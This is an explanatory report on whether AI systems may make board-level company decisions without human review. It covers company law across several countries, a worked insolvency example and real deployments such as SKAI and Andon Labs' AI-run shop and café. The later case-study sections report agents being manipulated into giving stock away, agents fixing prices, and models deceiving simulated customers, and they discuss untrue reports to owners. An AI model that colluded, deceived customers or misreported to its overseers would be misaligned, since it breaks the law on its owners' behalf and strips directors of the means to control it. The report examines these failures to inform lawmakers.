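# AI systems that make board-level decisions without human review: the legal options and their limits

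## Companies, boards and decisions that no human reviews

A board-level decision is one that the law, or a company's own constitution, gives to its board of directors, such as setting strategy, making a major acquisition, paying a dividend or appointing top managers. People have always made these decisions, recently with much help from software. An AI system that can sign contracts and move money can now make such a decision and carry it out, committing the company before anyone has read the terms. Some institutions have openly used AI in the boardroom. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave a system a board vote in 2025, according to the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*. Legislators have to decide whether to allow AI systems to make these decisions and who is responsible when one goes wrong, and both questions depend on some basic company law.

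### The company and its board

A company is a legal person, separate from its investors, so it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. In *Robots in the Boardroom*, Möslein lists legal personality, limited liability and management by a board among the features that companies share worldwide.

Limited liability means that creditors, the people and firms a company owes money to, can claim against the company's assets but not its shareholders' own. Shareholders can therefore lose no more than the value of their shares, and creditors bear any debts that exceed the company's assets. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, notes that lawyers have called limited liability a "privilege". As conditions of limited liability, English law requires the company to register with the state, disclose its directors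 and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts.

Shareholders elect the board to run the company. English law supplies a template constitution for small companies, the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, which makes the directors responsible for managing the business and lets them use all the company's powers to do so. As a rule, they decide together, by majority at a meeting or unanimously outside one, and must ensure the company keeps a written record of each such decision for ten years. Shareholders can direct the board's future actions by special resolution, but they cannot use one to undo what the board has already done.

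Under this arrangement, directors manage other people's money, and Adam Smith complained in the eighteenth century that they would never watch over it as partners watch over their own. The main legal response has been to impose duties on directors. In the United Kingdom, the *Companies Act 2006* sets these out, and they are roughly duties of care and loyalty.

The duty of care requires a director to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person. Under the Act, that person has the knowledge and experience reasonably expected of someone doing the director's job, plus any further knowledge the particular director has. The official note *Duty to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence* explains that courts used to consider only the director's own knowledge and experience, which held ignorant directors to a lower standard. Today, a director who hands a large budget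 to an AI system cannot rely on ignorance of AI alone as a defence.

Loyalty requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, will best promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, and to avoid conflicts between their own interests and the company's. The Act also requires each director to exercise independent judgment, and it preserves older rules that require directors to consider the creditors in some circumstances, mainly when insolvency is near.

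Directors owe all these duties to the company, so a supplier with an unpaid invoice cannot normally sue a careless director for breaking them. The claim belongs to the company, whose board is usually reluctant to sue its own members. If the company collapses, a liquidator, who collects its assets for its creditors, usually decides whether to sue.

The *Model Articles* let directors delegate any of their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit, and take the power back at any time. Whether software can count as a "person" is open to argument. Directors who delegate a power remain responsible for overseeing how it is used. Möslein quotes the English judgment in *Re Barings*, which followed the collapse of a bank under one trader's losses, as saying that a director who delegates must still supervise. Möslein suggests that directors who delegate to AI must therefore choose the system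 and its tasks with care and understand at least in outline how it works. Möslein adds, more tentatively, that people may have to double-check the system's decisions.

### AI that informs, shares or takes a decision

Möslein sorts AI systems by who holds the right to decide. An *assisted* system carries out set tasks, such as screening possible acquisitions, while people make the decisions. With an *augmented* system, people and the machine share the decision. An *autonomous* system alone holds the right to decide, either because people have come to trust it or because the decisions come too fast, or draw on too much data, for people to make.

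Lawyers disagree about what counts as augmented AI, the middle category. Floris Mertens, in Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023), uses the same labels but describes augmented AI as contributing to the board's judgement without holding any decision right. An AI system with one vote among four directors would be augmented under Möslein's definition, because it shares the decision, but autonomous under Mertens's, because it holds a decision right. A statute that used the word "augmented" without defining it would leave this disagreement unresolved.

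A more practical test is what happens if the people do nothing. Suppose an AI system recommends buying a competitor. If nothing happens until the directors vote, the system has informed the decision. If the purchase needs approval from both the system and a director, they share the decision. If the system can sign and pay by itself, it makes the decision. Unless a person examines that decision and can stop it before it takes effect, it is autonomous in the sense relevant to the legal options below.

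However, people with the formal right to decide may still defer to the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting autonomously. This is sensible advice for an organisation designing its own controls, but it would be hard to apply as a legal definition, because a court would have to work out how much thought a director gave to a recommendation before approving it.

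### Three kinds of human control

People can control a system's decisions at different moments, and the word "oversight" often covers all of them.

*Approval before the act* means that nothing happens until a person says yes, so the deal waits if that person is unavailable. *Watching with power to stop* means that the deal goes ahead unless a person intervenes in time, so an inattentive watcher lets it through. *Review afterwards* takes place once the decision has taken effect. The reviewer may find a fault, withdraw the system's authority or start a lawsuit, but the money has already been paid.

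EDPS treats the time before an output takes effect as critical, because a person can still prevent the harm. Approval and watching both happen during that time, and a decision made with neither is "without real-time oversight". A company can therefore run its AI system without real-time oversight even if it commissions a thorough audit every quarter.

Where the law requires live human review, a person must examine the decision and be able to stop it before it takes effect. An employee who watches a screen of daily totals has not examined any particular purchase, and neither have directors who approved a general acquisitions policy six months ago. The reviewer's authority matters as much as their attention. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust pupils' grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. EDPS cites this as a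 case of symbolic human involvement. It describes an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system.

### The accountability gap

An AI system currently has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Anyone who suffers a loss has to find a person or company behind it. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for cases in which no such person or company is liable. Even with a valid claim, a creditor recovers nothing if the defendant is bankrupt or nobody can prove the claim. The accountability gap includes these cases as well as the liability gap, and can be identified by asking four questions.

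**Can a responsible person be identified?** One firm may develop the underlying AI model, another prepare the data, a third adapt the model and build it into a product, and a fourth use it. The Law Commission finds it unclear what duties each firm owes to the person at the end of the chain. In a boardroom case, the company that used the system is at least an obvious starting point, since its name and registered office are known.

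Fault can be hard to prove when an AI system causes harm. Negligence requires a breach of duty and reasonably foreseeable harm. The Law Commission imagines a well-tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Some such injury was foreseeable, yet a maker who took every reasonable precaution may have breached no duty. Offences that depend on a state of mind are even harder to prove. In another of the Commission's examples, an AI system learns that false statements win over investors and sends such statements without any employee reading them. The offence requires knowledge or recklessness, and it may be difficult to prove either against the company.

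Creditors may go unpaid because limited liability caps what they can recover and directors' savings are small compared with corporate losses. Insurance may cover the shortfall, but the Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to obtain.

A claim may be hard to prove because even a system's developers may be unable to explain why it produced a given output. The claimant will probably need costly expert evidence, and trade secrecy may prevent the expert from seeing the data.

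People disagree about how often these questions end in a real gap. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told an audience that in practice there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", according to the Law Gazette. That is a good answer on who might be responsible but a weaker one on whether they were at fault, since deploying the system may have been reasonable. It also does not help a creditor whose debtor has run out of money.

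The Law Commission also argues that not every gap is a defect, because harm often goes without a remedy when people cause it too. A human board can ruin a company through a careful, honest acquisition without being liable to anyone. So the case for a new law has to rest on losses for which a human board would have been liable, or which it would probably have prevented.

### A worked case

The following company is fictional, and its figures are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

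An English company has assets of £60m and debts of £45m, which leaves £15m for its shareholders. Its three directors, all human, gave an AI system a mandate to buy businesses on the company's behalf. They have not reviewed anything it has done in the past eight months. The system then pays £40m for a business worth £5m without anyone reviewing the deal first.

| | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
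|---|---|---|
| Assets | £60m | £25m |
| Debts | £45m | £45m |
| Left for shareholders | £15m | Nothing |
| Creditors' shortfall | None | £20m |

The company has paid £40m in cash for a business worth £5m, so it has lost £35m and the sellers have gained the same amount. Shareholders are paid after creditors, so they absorb the first £15m of the loss, and limited liability protects them from the rest. The creditors lose the other £20m. If they all rank equally and winding up the company costs nothing, they recover about 56p for every pound owed.

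The system had also sold shares based on confidential information, which saved the company a £1m loss. The £60m already includes that benefit, so the table needs no adjustment. The sale hurt whoever bought the shares without the information. It also raises a separate difficulty, because the law on such dealing often depends on what a person knew.

The same system also makes 600 smaller commitments a day. At that rate, it has made about 145,000 since the directors last checked.

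The possible defendants are the directors, the company and perhaps the developer. Eight months without a review looks like a serious lapse of care. But a claimant would also have to show that proper care would have prevented the loss, and a board that checked the system every month could still have lost £35m between two checks. A more obvious problem is that the company cannot cover its debts and three individuals are unlikely to have £20m between them. The records may also be sparse, since the *Model Articles* require a record of decisions "taken by the directors", which read literally includes the mandate but not the purchase.

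### The options

A legislature could prohibit autonomous decisions at board level, so that the £40m purchase would need a human's approval. It could allow them but require the company to name a human supervisor who answers for what the system decides. It could instead limit the system with spending caps, compulsory delays and records good enough to reconstruct a decision. Any cap below £40m would have blocked this purchase even though every director was asleep, provided the system could not get round it. Liability rules apply after the event and make directors, the company or the developer pay. In this case they help the creditors only if someone liable has the money or the insurance. The legislature could also license companies run by AI systems, on conditions such as minimum capital. A single statute could combine several of these options, for instance by prohibiting autonomous decisions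 on the largest transactions and requiring caps and records for the 600 daily commitments.

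## What AI systems have decided so far, in boardrooms and in tests

Companies have announced AI "directors" since 2014, but none of the three best-known systems could commit its company to anything on its own. Other AI systems buy goods, set prices and hire staff with little supervision, but they run vending machines, a shop and a café, mostly as research. Legislatures therefore have some evidence about AI on boards and some about autonomous decisions, but very little about AI making board decisions autonomously.

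### VITAL and Aiden Insight

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) treats this as the first official announcement of its kind. Board Agenda mentions a denial, made at the time, that the technology was AI.

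VITAL had no legal personality, so its power came from an agreement among the human directors. Dmitriy Kaminskiy of Deep Knowledge Ventures said in 2017 that the board would make no positive investment decision "without corroboration by Vital". That let the program veto investments the directors wanted to make, but the firm did not invest on a favourable analysis if the directors were unconvinced.

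A law that kept AI systems off boards would not affect this arrangement, because the veto did not depend on a seat. Board Agenda reports that Alissa Kole, a governance adviser, worries that boards could come to rely on an AI system so heavily that it gains a veto in practice. Whether a lawmaker should share that worry depends on what the system can block. A veto over new investments works much like a strict credit check. In the worked case it would have done no harm, and if the £40m purchase had also needed a director's vote, someone would have had a chance to question the price. A veto is more dangerous when refusing would do more harm than approving, for instance when a company short of cash must accept a rescue loan within days.

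Aiden Insight, an AI system introduced in 2024 by the Abu Dhabi group International Holding Company (IHC), has less formal power than its publicity suggested. Board Agenda reported that IHC was adding an AI entity to its board to help with decisions, but IHC's own filing created the position of "Board Observer", and Romanova describes the system as non-voting. It follows the directors' discussion and offers data and proposals in real time. Its influence depends on how much the directors defer to it, which an outsider could not learn from a record of their votes.

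Romanova also lists AI "chief executives" at the Chinese firm NetDragon and the Polish company Dictador. A lawmaker cannot tell from these titles who can sign a contract or release a payment.

### SKAI's disputed vote

SKAI, the system on the board of Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna, is a harder case because the fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as an independent digital member with voting rights. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI on 26 September 2025. The fund holds state interests in oil, uranium, railways and power, worth about $88 billion at the end of 2025 according to *What Is Samruk-Kazyna?* (Yermasheva, 2026).

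The vote's legal force is doubtful. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to sit on a board. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025), writing for the law firm Unicase, explains that the fund's answer relies on a special law about the fund, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov points out that this provision covers who elects the directors but not who is eligible. The general company law applies wherever the special law makes no different rule.

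Ospanov's reading is more convincing. In *Board of Directors*, an account of its own governance, the fund Samruk-Kazyna says its criteria for choosing directors follow the joint-stock company law. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator also says the appointment breaches national law. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* (HKEXnews), part of a draft document for a Hong Kong share listing, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

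Voting procedure raises a separate problem. Of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, 16 were "absentee" meetings, in which directors vote by ballot without gathering. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether it would count towards the quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a valid decision. Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions, so a human operator who signed for SKAI might break that rule too.

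An invalid vote makes no difference when the human directors agree and have a quorum without it. But the board decides by simple majority, so if six human directors split three against three, SKAI's vote would decide the outcome. The attendance figures in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* imply that at most six humans took part in any 2025 meeting after SKAI joined. Six served throughout, and a seventh, elected in December, missed all three meetings they were due to attend. SKAI attended six of seven meetings, but the figures don't record votes, so they don't show whether such a split ever happened.

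SKAI's first meeting was on 17 October 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Birchall quotes the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI "voted on all the items". The agenda was a review of nine months' results, which is less consequential than approving an acquisition. Over the whole year, though, the board considered bond issues, purchases and sales of stakes in companies, and the 2026 budget. Boards normally consider budgets late in the year, so SKAI has probably voted on at least some board-level decisions. It voted alongside people, and its single vote would not have carried a motion without theirs.

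The law gives few people a reason to challenge those decisions. A director who was absent or voted against a decision can go to court. So can a shareholder, but the only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. Investors who deal with the fund's group had no say in the appointment but are still exposed to the legal uncertainty, so Ospanov advises them to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court strikes a decision down.

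It is also unclear in what sense SKAI is independent. The fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but later listed four directors as independent and SKAI only as a member. SKAI runs on computers owned by Kazakhtelecom, which the fund controls.

Officials promoted SKAI partly as an aid to transparency. In November 2026 the authorities detained the fund's chief executive, who also sat on the board, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. No court has found the executive guilty, and the authorities have not disclosed the details, so the case is not evidence about SKAI's performance. The case may still affect the pilot. On 1 December Kazakhstan's president ordered officials to propose reforms of the fund within a month (Smolina, 2026, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*).

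### How other boards use AI

Most boards that use AI use it to prepare. Birchall describes directors who summarise long papers with it, rehearse difficult meetings and tidy minutes. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks an AI system to argue against every deal.

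In a few cases, AI comes closer to making the decision. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards had reportedly used AI to break a deadlock, which is usually the chair's job. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote but calls this "very uncommon". These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that a legislator who counted only announced AI directors would miss some cases.

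Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in 2026. Of the directors, 49% said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, also cites a July 2026 survey by Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm. Nearly half of the public companies surveyed had not formally enabled or standardised AI use in board work, and most had no AI policy specific to the board.

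Both sponsors sell services to boards, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Jørgensen also works for Board Intelligence. Neither figure measures how many boards have let a system decide anything, since a board can review its division of labour without handing over any decisions. Deloitte's finding on policies is more useful to lawmakers, because a company without a policy may have no rule about which tasks a director can pass to an AI system or what record to keep of its advice.

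### Businesses that AI systems have run

Evidence of AI systems acting with less supervision comes from much smaller businesses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that studies autonomous AI, began with vending machines. According to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, the model made a series of bad deals and had an "identity crisis" in Anthropic's first trial, Project Vend.

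The two companies later put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. An AI agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

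Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending business over a long period. The company has reported that competing agents in these tests fixed prices and that models deceived simulated customers.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease and let an AI agent named Luna do what it wanted with the space, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna advertised jobs, held phone interviews and hired human staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna was in charge of hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people served customers and filled shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as in effect the chief executive.

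Publicity about the shop has overstated Luna's legal position. The podcast *World's first AI store manager* credits Luna with signing the lease. The shop's own website, Andon Market, describes the business as "AI-owned" and Luna as its "Owner", but an AI system without legal personality cannot own a shop. A supplier who relied on that description would not know whom to sue over an unpaid bill.

In August 2026, Luna was reported to have dismissed a worker. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, and that humans reviewed the decision before carrying it out. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had lost track of a policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). By September the shop was losing money.

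Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better under an agent named Mona. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

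The newest trial tested some of the strongest models available to the public. Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and web hosting. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026, and after 77 hours all 15 had lost money.

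GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. Every business made a loss, so an agent that spent nothing would have won. The ranking may reflect caution more than commercial skill.

### Failures that matter in law

Most of these errors, such as ordering too many candles, are bad judgment, which is rarely illegal for people either. The egg order is more relevant to a legislature, because a live reviewer who had seen the kitchen would probably have stopped it and prevented the loss.

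The newsroom trial showed a different weakness, as reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock. They were dealing with only one vending machine. The sellers in the worked case gained £35m from the system's mistake, so they had a far stronger reason to find out what would persuade it. A legislature should expect people to attack a system that can sign large contracts, and should not assume that its errors will be random.

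Luna failed to keep applying a policy it had written. This matters for delegation because the directors in the worked case relied on an AI system to keep applying its mandate for eight months.

The price-fixing in Vending-Bench would be unlawful in a real market, since competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices. A spending cap would not prevent it, because rivals can agree on prices without spending anything. Price-fixing can also raise profits, so owners who look only at results may be pleased with a system that is breaking the law on their behalf.

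An untrue report to the owner does a different kind of damage from deceiving customers, because directors who supervise a system through its own reports lose their means of control. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's official account of SKAI's first meeting, shows why independent checks are useful. SKAI reported to the board that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75%, which matches the totals of 721 billion tenge and 411 billion a year earlier. But the same account gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for 2025, and 414 contracts with 516 producers for 2024. Fewer contracts than producers looks like a mistake. It could be SKAI's or the press office's, and a director would need the underlying records to find out.

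### From a café to a large company

The losses in these trials do not show that AI systems manage worse than people, because no human managers ran matched businesses on the same terms. New shops and cafés often lose money under human management too, and few businesses of any kind make a profit in their first 77 hours. Publicity also distorts the results, since some visitors come to see the AI system, or to trick it, and would never have visited an ordinary shop.

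Large companies also differ in having accountants, lawyers and banks that might question a strange payment before it is made. But the £40m purchase is tens of thousands of times larger than the $1,000 each agent had in the latest trial, and a company can recover more easily from a hundred bad egg orders than from one bad acquisition. A test more relevant to legislatures would give an agent a company's accounts, an overpriced acquisition target and sellers with a reason to mislead it, and would give the same papers to a human board.

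## Reading what company law already forbids

Kazakhstan's company law allows only human beings to be directors, so SKAI's board seat there is in doubt. Many company statutes have a similar rule, but it covers only who may hold the title of director, and VITAL's veto did not depend on that title. A reader checking what a statute forbids has to ask whether an AI system may be a director, whether the directors may delegate their powers to it, and whether the law would treat it as a director because it does a director's job.

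### May an AI system hold the office?

A natural-person rule requires some or all directors to be human beings. Six company laws compare as follows.

| Law | Provision | Who may be a director |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | General Corporation Law, section 141(b) | Natural persons only |
| Germany | Stock Corporation Act (AktG), section 76(3) | Natural persons with full legal capacity only |
| Australia | Corporations Act 2001, section 201B | Individuals aged 18 or over only |
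| India | Companies Act 2013, section 149(1) | Individuals only |
| South Africa | Companies Act 2008, section 69(7)(a) | No companies, trusts or similar bodies, but no express rule that directors must be human |
| United Kingdom | Companies Act 2006, section 155 | At least one natural person |

Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A company's own documents can add qualifications but cannot remove this one.

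German stock corporations have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the management board. Only humans can sit on either board, under sections 76(3) and 100(1) of the statute on stock corporations. Section 6(2) of the statute on the GmbH, Germany's private limited company, sets the same rule for its managers. Both statutes are on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's collection of federal statutes.

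The Australian rule, published on the legal database AustLII, is just as direct. Software would also have trouble meeting other Australian requirements. *Directors' Duties in Australia* (Association of Corporate Counsel, 2025) lists written consent before appointment and a minimum number of directors who ordinarily live in the country. India has similar requirements. In Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, the lawyer Jenil Jain points out that every Indian director needs an identification number, which involves an electronic check against the national identity system.

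In South Africa, the same result follows by inference. The statute bars juristic persons (companies, trusts and other bodies that the law treats as persons) from being directors. Jacobsberg (2023), in *Law (net yet) on side of robots in the boardroom*, reasons that only persons can have the rights and duties the statute gives directors, and that excluding juristic persons leaves only human beings.

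The United Kingdom has the weakest rule. The official note on section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* explains that once a company has one human director, any "legal person" can fill the other seats. An AI system is ineligible only because it is not a legal person.

Companies can still sit on UK boards, as Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors* confirms, so Bar and Bench is wrong to say that the UK has required every director to be human since 2015. Parliament did pass such a rule, section 156A of the *Companies Act 2006*, but the Act's text as revised to August 2026 shows it in force only "for specified purposes". Mondaq's *Directors and ECCTA 2023* gives no start date for the restrictions. Once section 156A is fully in force, appointing a non-human director will be an offence and the appointment will be void, unless regulations make an exception.

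According to Companies House's *Third progress report* (2026), new directors have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025. Each individual who passes the check receives a personal code and links it to their appointments. An AI system could not pass such a check under its own name.

Where the law allows one company to be a director of another, someone could try to have an AI system run the corporate director. Veys, in *The (partial) replacement of human directors by AI-systems*, describes how this might work in Belgium. The founders set up a company that does whatever the system decides, then have it appointed to another company's board. Belgian law requires the corporate director to name a human permanent representative. In the UK, the corporate director would need a human director of its own under section 155 if it were a UK company. Neither requirement ensures that the human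 reads anything before the corporate director votes.

The differences between these laws would matter more if a legislature gave AI systems legal personality. Delaware, Germany, Australia and India would still exclude them because they are not human, and South Africa's bar on juristic persons would then apply to them. In the UK, an AI system could join a board with only one human director, unless section 156A was fully in force by then.

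Rules about directors also do not cover other senior jobs. Freshfields' *AI, Boardrooms and the Law* (2026) states that most jurisdictions require officers as well as directors to be natural persons. Delaware has no such express rule for officers. Section 142 lets the bylaws or the board decide which officers a company has and what they do. It refers to a "person" holding several offices, so an AI "chief executive" could still face a challenge, but a much weaker one than under section 141(b).

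### May the board hand over the decision?

Large companies cannot function without delegation, so Delaware's section 141(a) requires the business to be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. This lets directors decide strategy and leave managers to run the company. Section 198A of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* uses almost the same words, as a default that a company's constitution can change.

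Neither provision specifies how close the direction must be. A mandate with a price limit, a list of targets and monthly reports looks like direction. If the directors have not looked at an AI system's work for eight months, it is much harder to say that the system is acting under their direction.

Delaware's section 141(a) also lets a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, give the board's powers to "such person or persons" as the certificate provides. Section 141(b) uses "natural person" to mean a human being, so "person" in section 141(a) probably includes companies, but not necessarily software. The law on committees is clearer. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* notes that a board can delegate almost all its authority to a committee, but the committee's members must be directors and therefore human.

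Another Delaware rule, section 141(f), lets directors act without meeting if they all consent. Their consent can take effect on a future event, as long as the event happens within 60 days and the directors have not withdrawn it. A board could presumably consent to buying a named business once an AI system reports that the price has fallen below a set figure. The directors would have chosen the business and the price, and their consent would lapse after 60 days. A standing mandate to buy whatever the system selects does not fit this rule, because there is no particular purchase to consent to.

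#### Independent judgment in the UK and South Africa

Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to exercise independent judgment. A director who approves everything an AI system proposes without thinking about it has probably broken this duty. But a director does not break it by following an agreement, duly made by the company, that restricts the directors' future discretion, or by acting in a way that the company's constitution authorises.

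If shareholders changed the articles so that an AI system decided all acquisitions below £50m, the exception for the constitution would give a director who followed the new articles a good answer to a claim under section 173. The duties of care and good faith would still apply, and a court might doubt that the exception covers directors who give up judgment altogether.

Jacobsberg sees no obstacle in South African law to company documents that require the board to consult an AI system or let the system settle deadlocks, as a chair's casting vote does. But section 76 protects a director's decision only if the director took reasonably diligent steps to become informed and had a rational basis for believing that the decision was in the company's interests. Jacobsberg concludes that directors can never be excused from applying their own minds. On that view, a company could give the system a casting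 vote, but the directors would still have to form their own opinion on the result.

#### Germany's non-delegable core

Under German law, whether a management board may delegate a decision depends on the kind of decision. Section 76(1) requires the board to manage the company "on its own responsibility". FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a set of university lecture notes, distinguishes leading the company under section 76 from conducting its business under section 77. The prevailing view among German lawyers is that the board cannot delegate core leadership decisions, including those on strategy, business policy and organisation, to an employee or a machine. Others may prepare these decisions, but the board must make them. It may delegate more routine business if it chooses, instructs and supervises the delegate properly.

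Freshfields reports that most European jurisdictions likewise do not allow a company to transfer management authority to an AI system.

The statute does not list what belongs to the core, so directors cannot look up whether a £2m purchase does. Section 77(1) offers some indirect support for a strict reading. It does not allow a company's by-laws to let one or more members of the management board overrule the majority, and it would be strange if the by-laws could give that power to software. The core is easier to defend for stock corporations than for a GmbH, whose shareholders, according to FAU, can take over any management decision and instruct the managers.

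#### Taking advice from an AI system

A board that asks an AI system for advice and then decides has not delegated the decision. According to Freshfields, German-language writers apply the Federal Court of Justice's *ISION* ruling, which concerned advice from human experts, to advice from AI. On this approach, the board must choose the adviser carefully, define the task clearly, check that the answer is plausible and make its own assessment. Directors who let the answer take effect without reading it do not meet the last two conditions.

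Delaware's section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers, employees and committees, or on "any other person" they reasonably believe to be an expert. South Africa's list of those directors may rely on also consists of persons, which Jacobsberg takes to mean people or companies that can be held legally liable for negligence. A director who relies on a human analyst's report is therefore probably protected even if the analyst used AI, but a director who relies directly on the AI system may not be, unless its output counts as a company record.

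#### Must a delegate be a person?

*Rights of directors*, a guide from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), explains that section 198D of Australia's Corporations Act lets directors delegate any of their powers unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. Section 190 then makes them responsible for what the delegate does, as if they had done it themselves, unless they reasonably believed that the delegate was reliable and competent and would respect a director's duties. Indigenous corporations have a separate statute, but *Delegating board powers*, guidance from their regulator, ORIC, similarly says that a board can delegate its power "but never liability".

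Section 198D ends its list of delegates with "any other person", while AICD uses "anyone" for those who may receive a power. In *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations* (2023), the Australian judge James Edelman defines a delegate as "a person who acts for themself". He was writing about when companies are liable, not about boards, but if his definition applied to section 198D, an AI system could not be a delegate.

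On that reading, the directors would have had no power under section 198D to give the system its mandate, yet they would not automatically answer for what it did, because section 190 would not apply either. A claimant would have to argue that the directors had made the purchase themselves, using software as a tool, or that they had been careless in leaving the software unsupervised. If the system does count as a delegate, the purchase is treated as the directors' own and they need the defence. A legislature could remove the doubt by making directors answer for any "person or system" that exercises their powers.

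### Can an AI system be a director in fact?

Courts can treat someone as a director without a formal appointment. Otherwise, someone a court had banned from running companies could still run one through friends. A *de facto director* does a director's job without a valid appointment. A *shadow director* is someone outside the board whose instructions its members usually follow.

Section 250 of the UK *Companies Act 2006* defines a director as "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". Section 251 defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on, and section 170(5) applies directors' general duties to shadow directors as far as they can apply. Law Handbook SA's *Who can be a director?* describes a similar rule in Australia, where someone involved in a company's affairs may count as a director without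 being appointed.

An AI system that picks acquisitions, negotiates them and pays for them does much of a director's job. The word "person" is again the obstacle to treating it as a director, and here the requirement has a practical purpose. Directors' duties are useful because the company can recover money from a director who breaks them and perhaps have the director banned from office. If a court called an AI system a de facto director, it would have nobody to give judgment against. Veys considers treating AI systems as de facto directors, and recommends compulsory insurance and a permanent human representative so that claimants would have someone to pursue.

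Legal personality alone would not solve this. Indian courts have long recognised Hindu deities as legal persons, but according to Bar and Bench, a deity acts through a human manager, who is accountable. An AI system with legal personality but no such manager would still need its own assets, as would a type of company without human members.

These doctrines can apply to a person who controls a board through an AI system. India's section 2(60) extends liability for some company offences to anyone on whose "advice, directions or instructions" the board is accustomed to act. Bar and Bench reads this too broadly when it argues that it covers whoever configured, deployed or habitually deferred to the system. The people who deferred to it are often the directors, who are liable anyway, and an engineer who set up the system two years ago has not told the board to make any particular decision. In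 the UK, section 251 also excludes people whose advice the directors follow only because they give it in a professional capacity, which could protect a consultant.

A better candidate for shadow director is a dominant shareholder who sets the system to favour certain sellers, knowing that the directors will go along with it. Even then, the definition depends on what the directors do. VITAL's board, which would not invest without the program's agreement, came close to the pattern of obedience it describes. Directors who have stopped paying attention are not obeying anyone, and if the system signs and pays by itself, they may never act on the shareholder's instructions.

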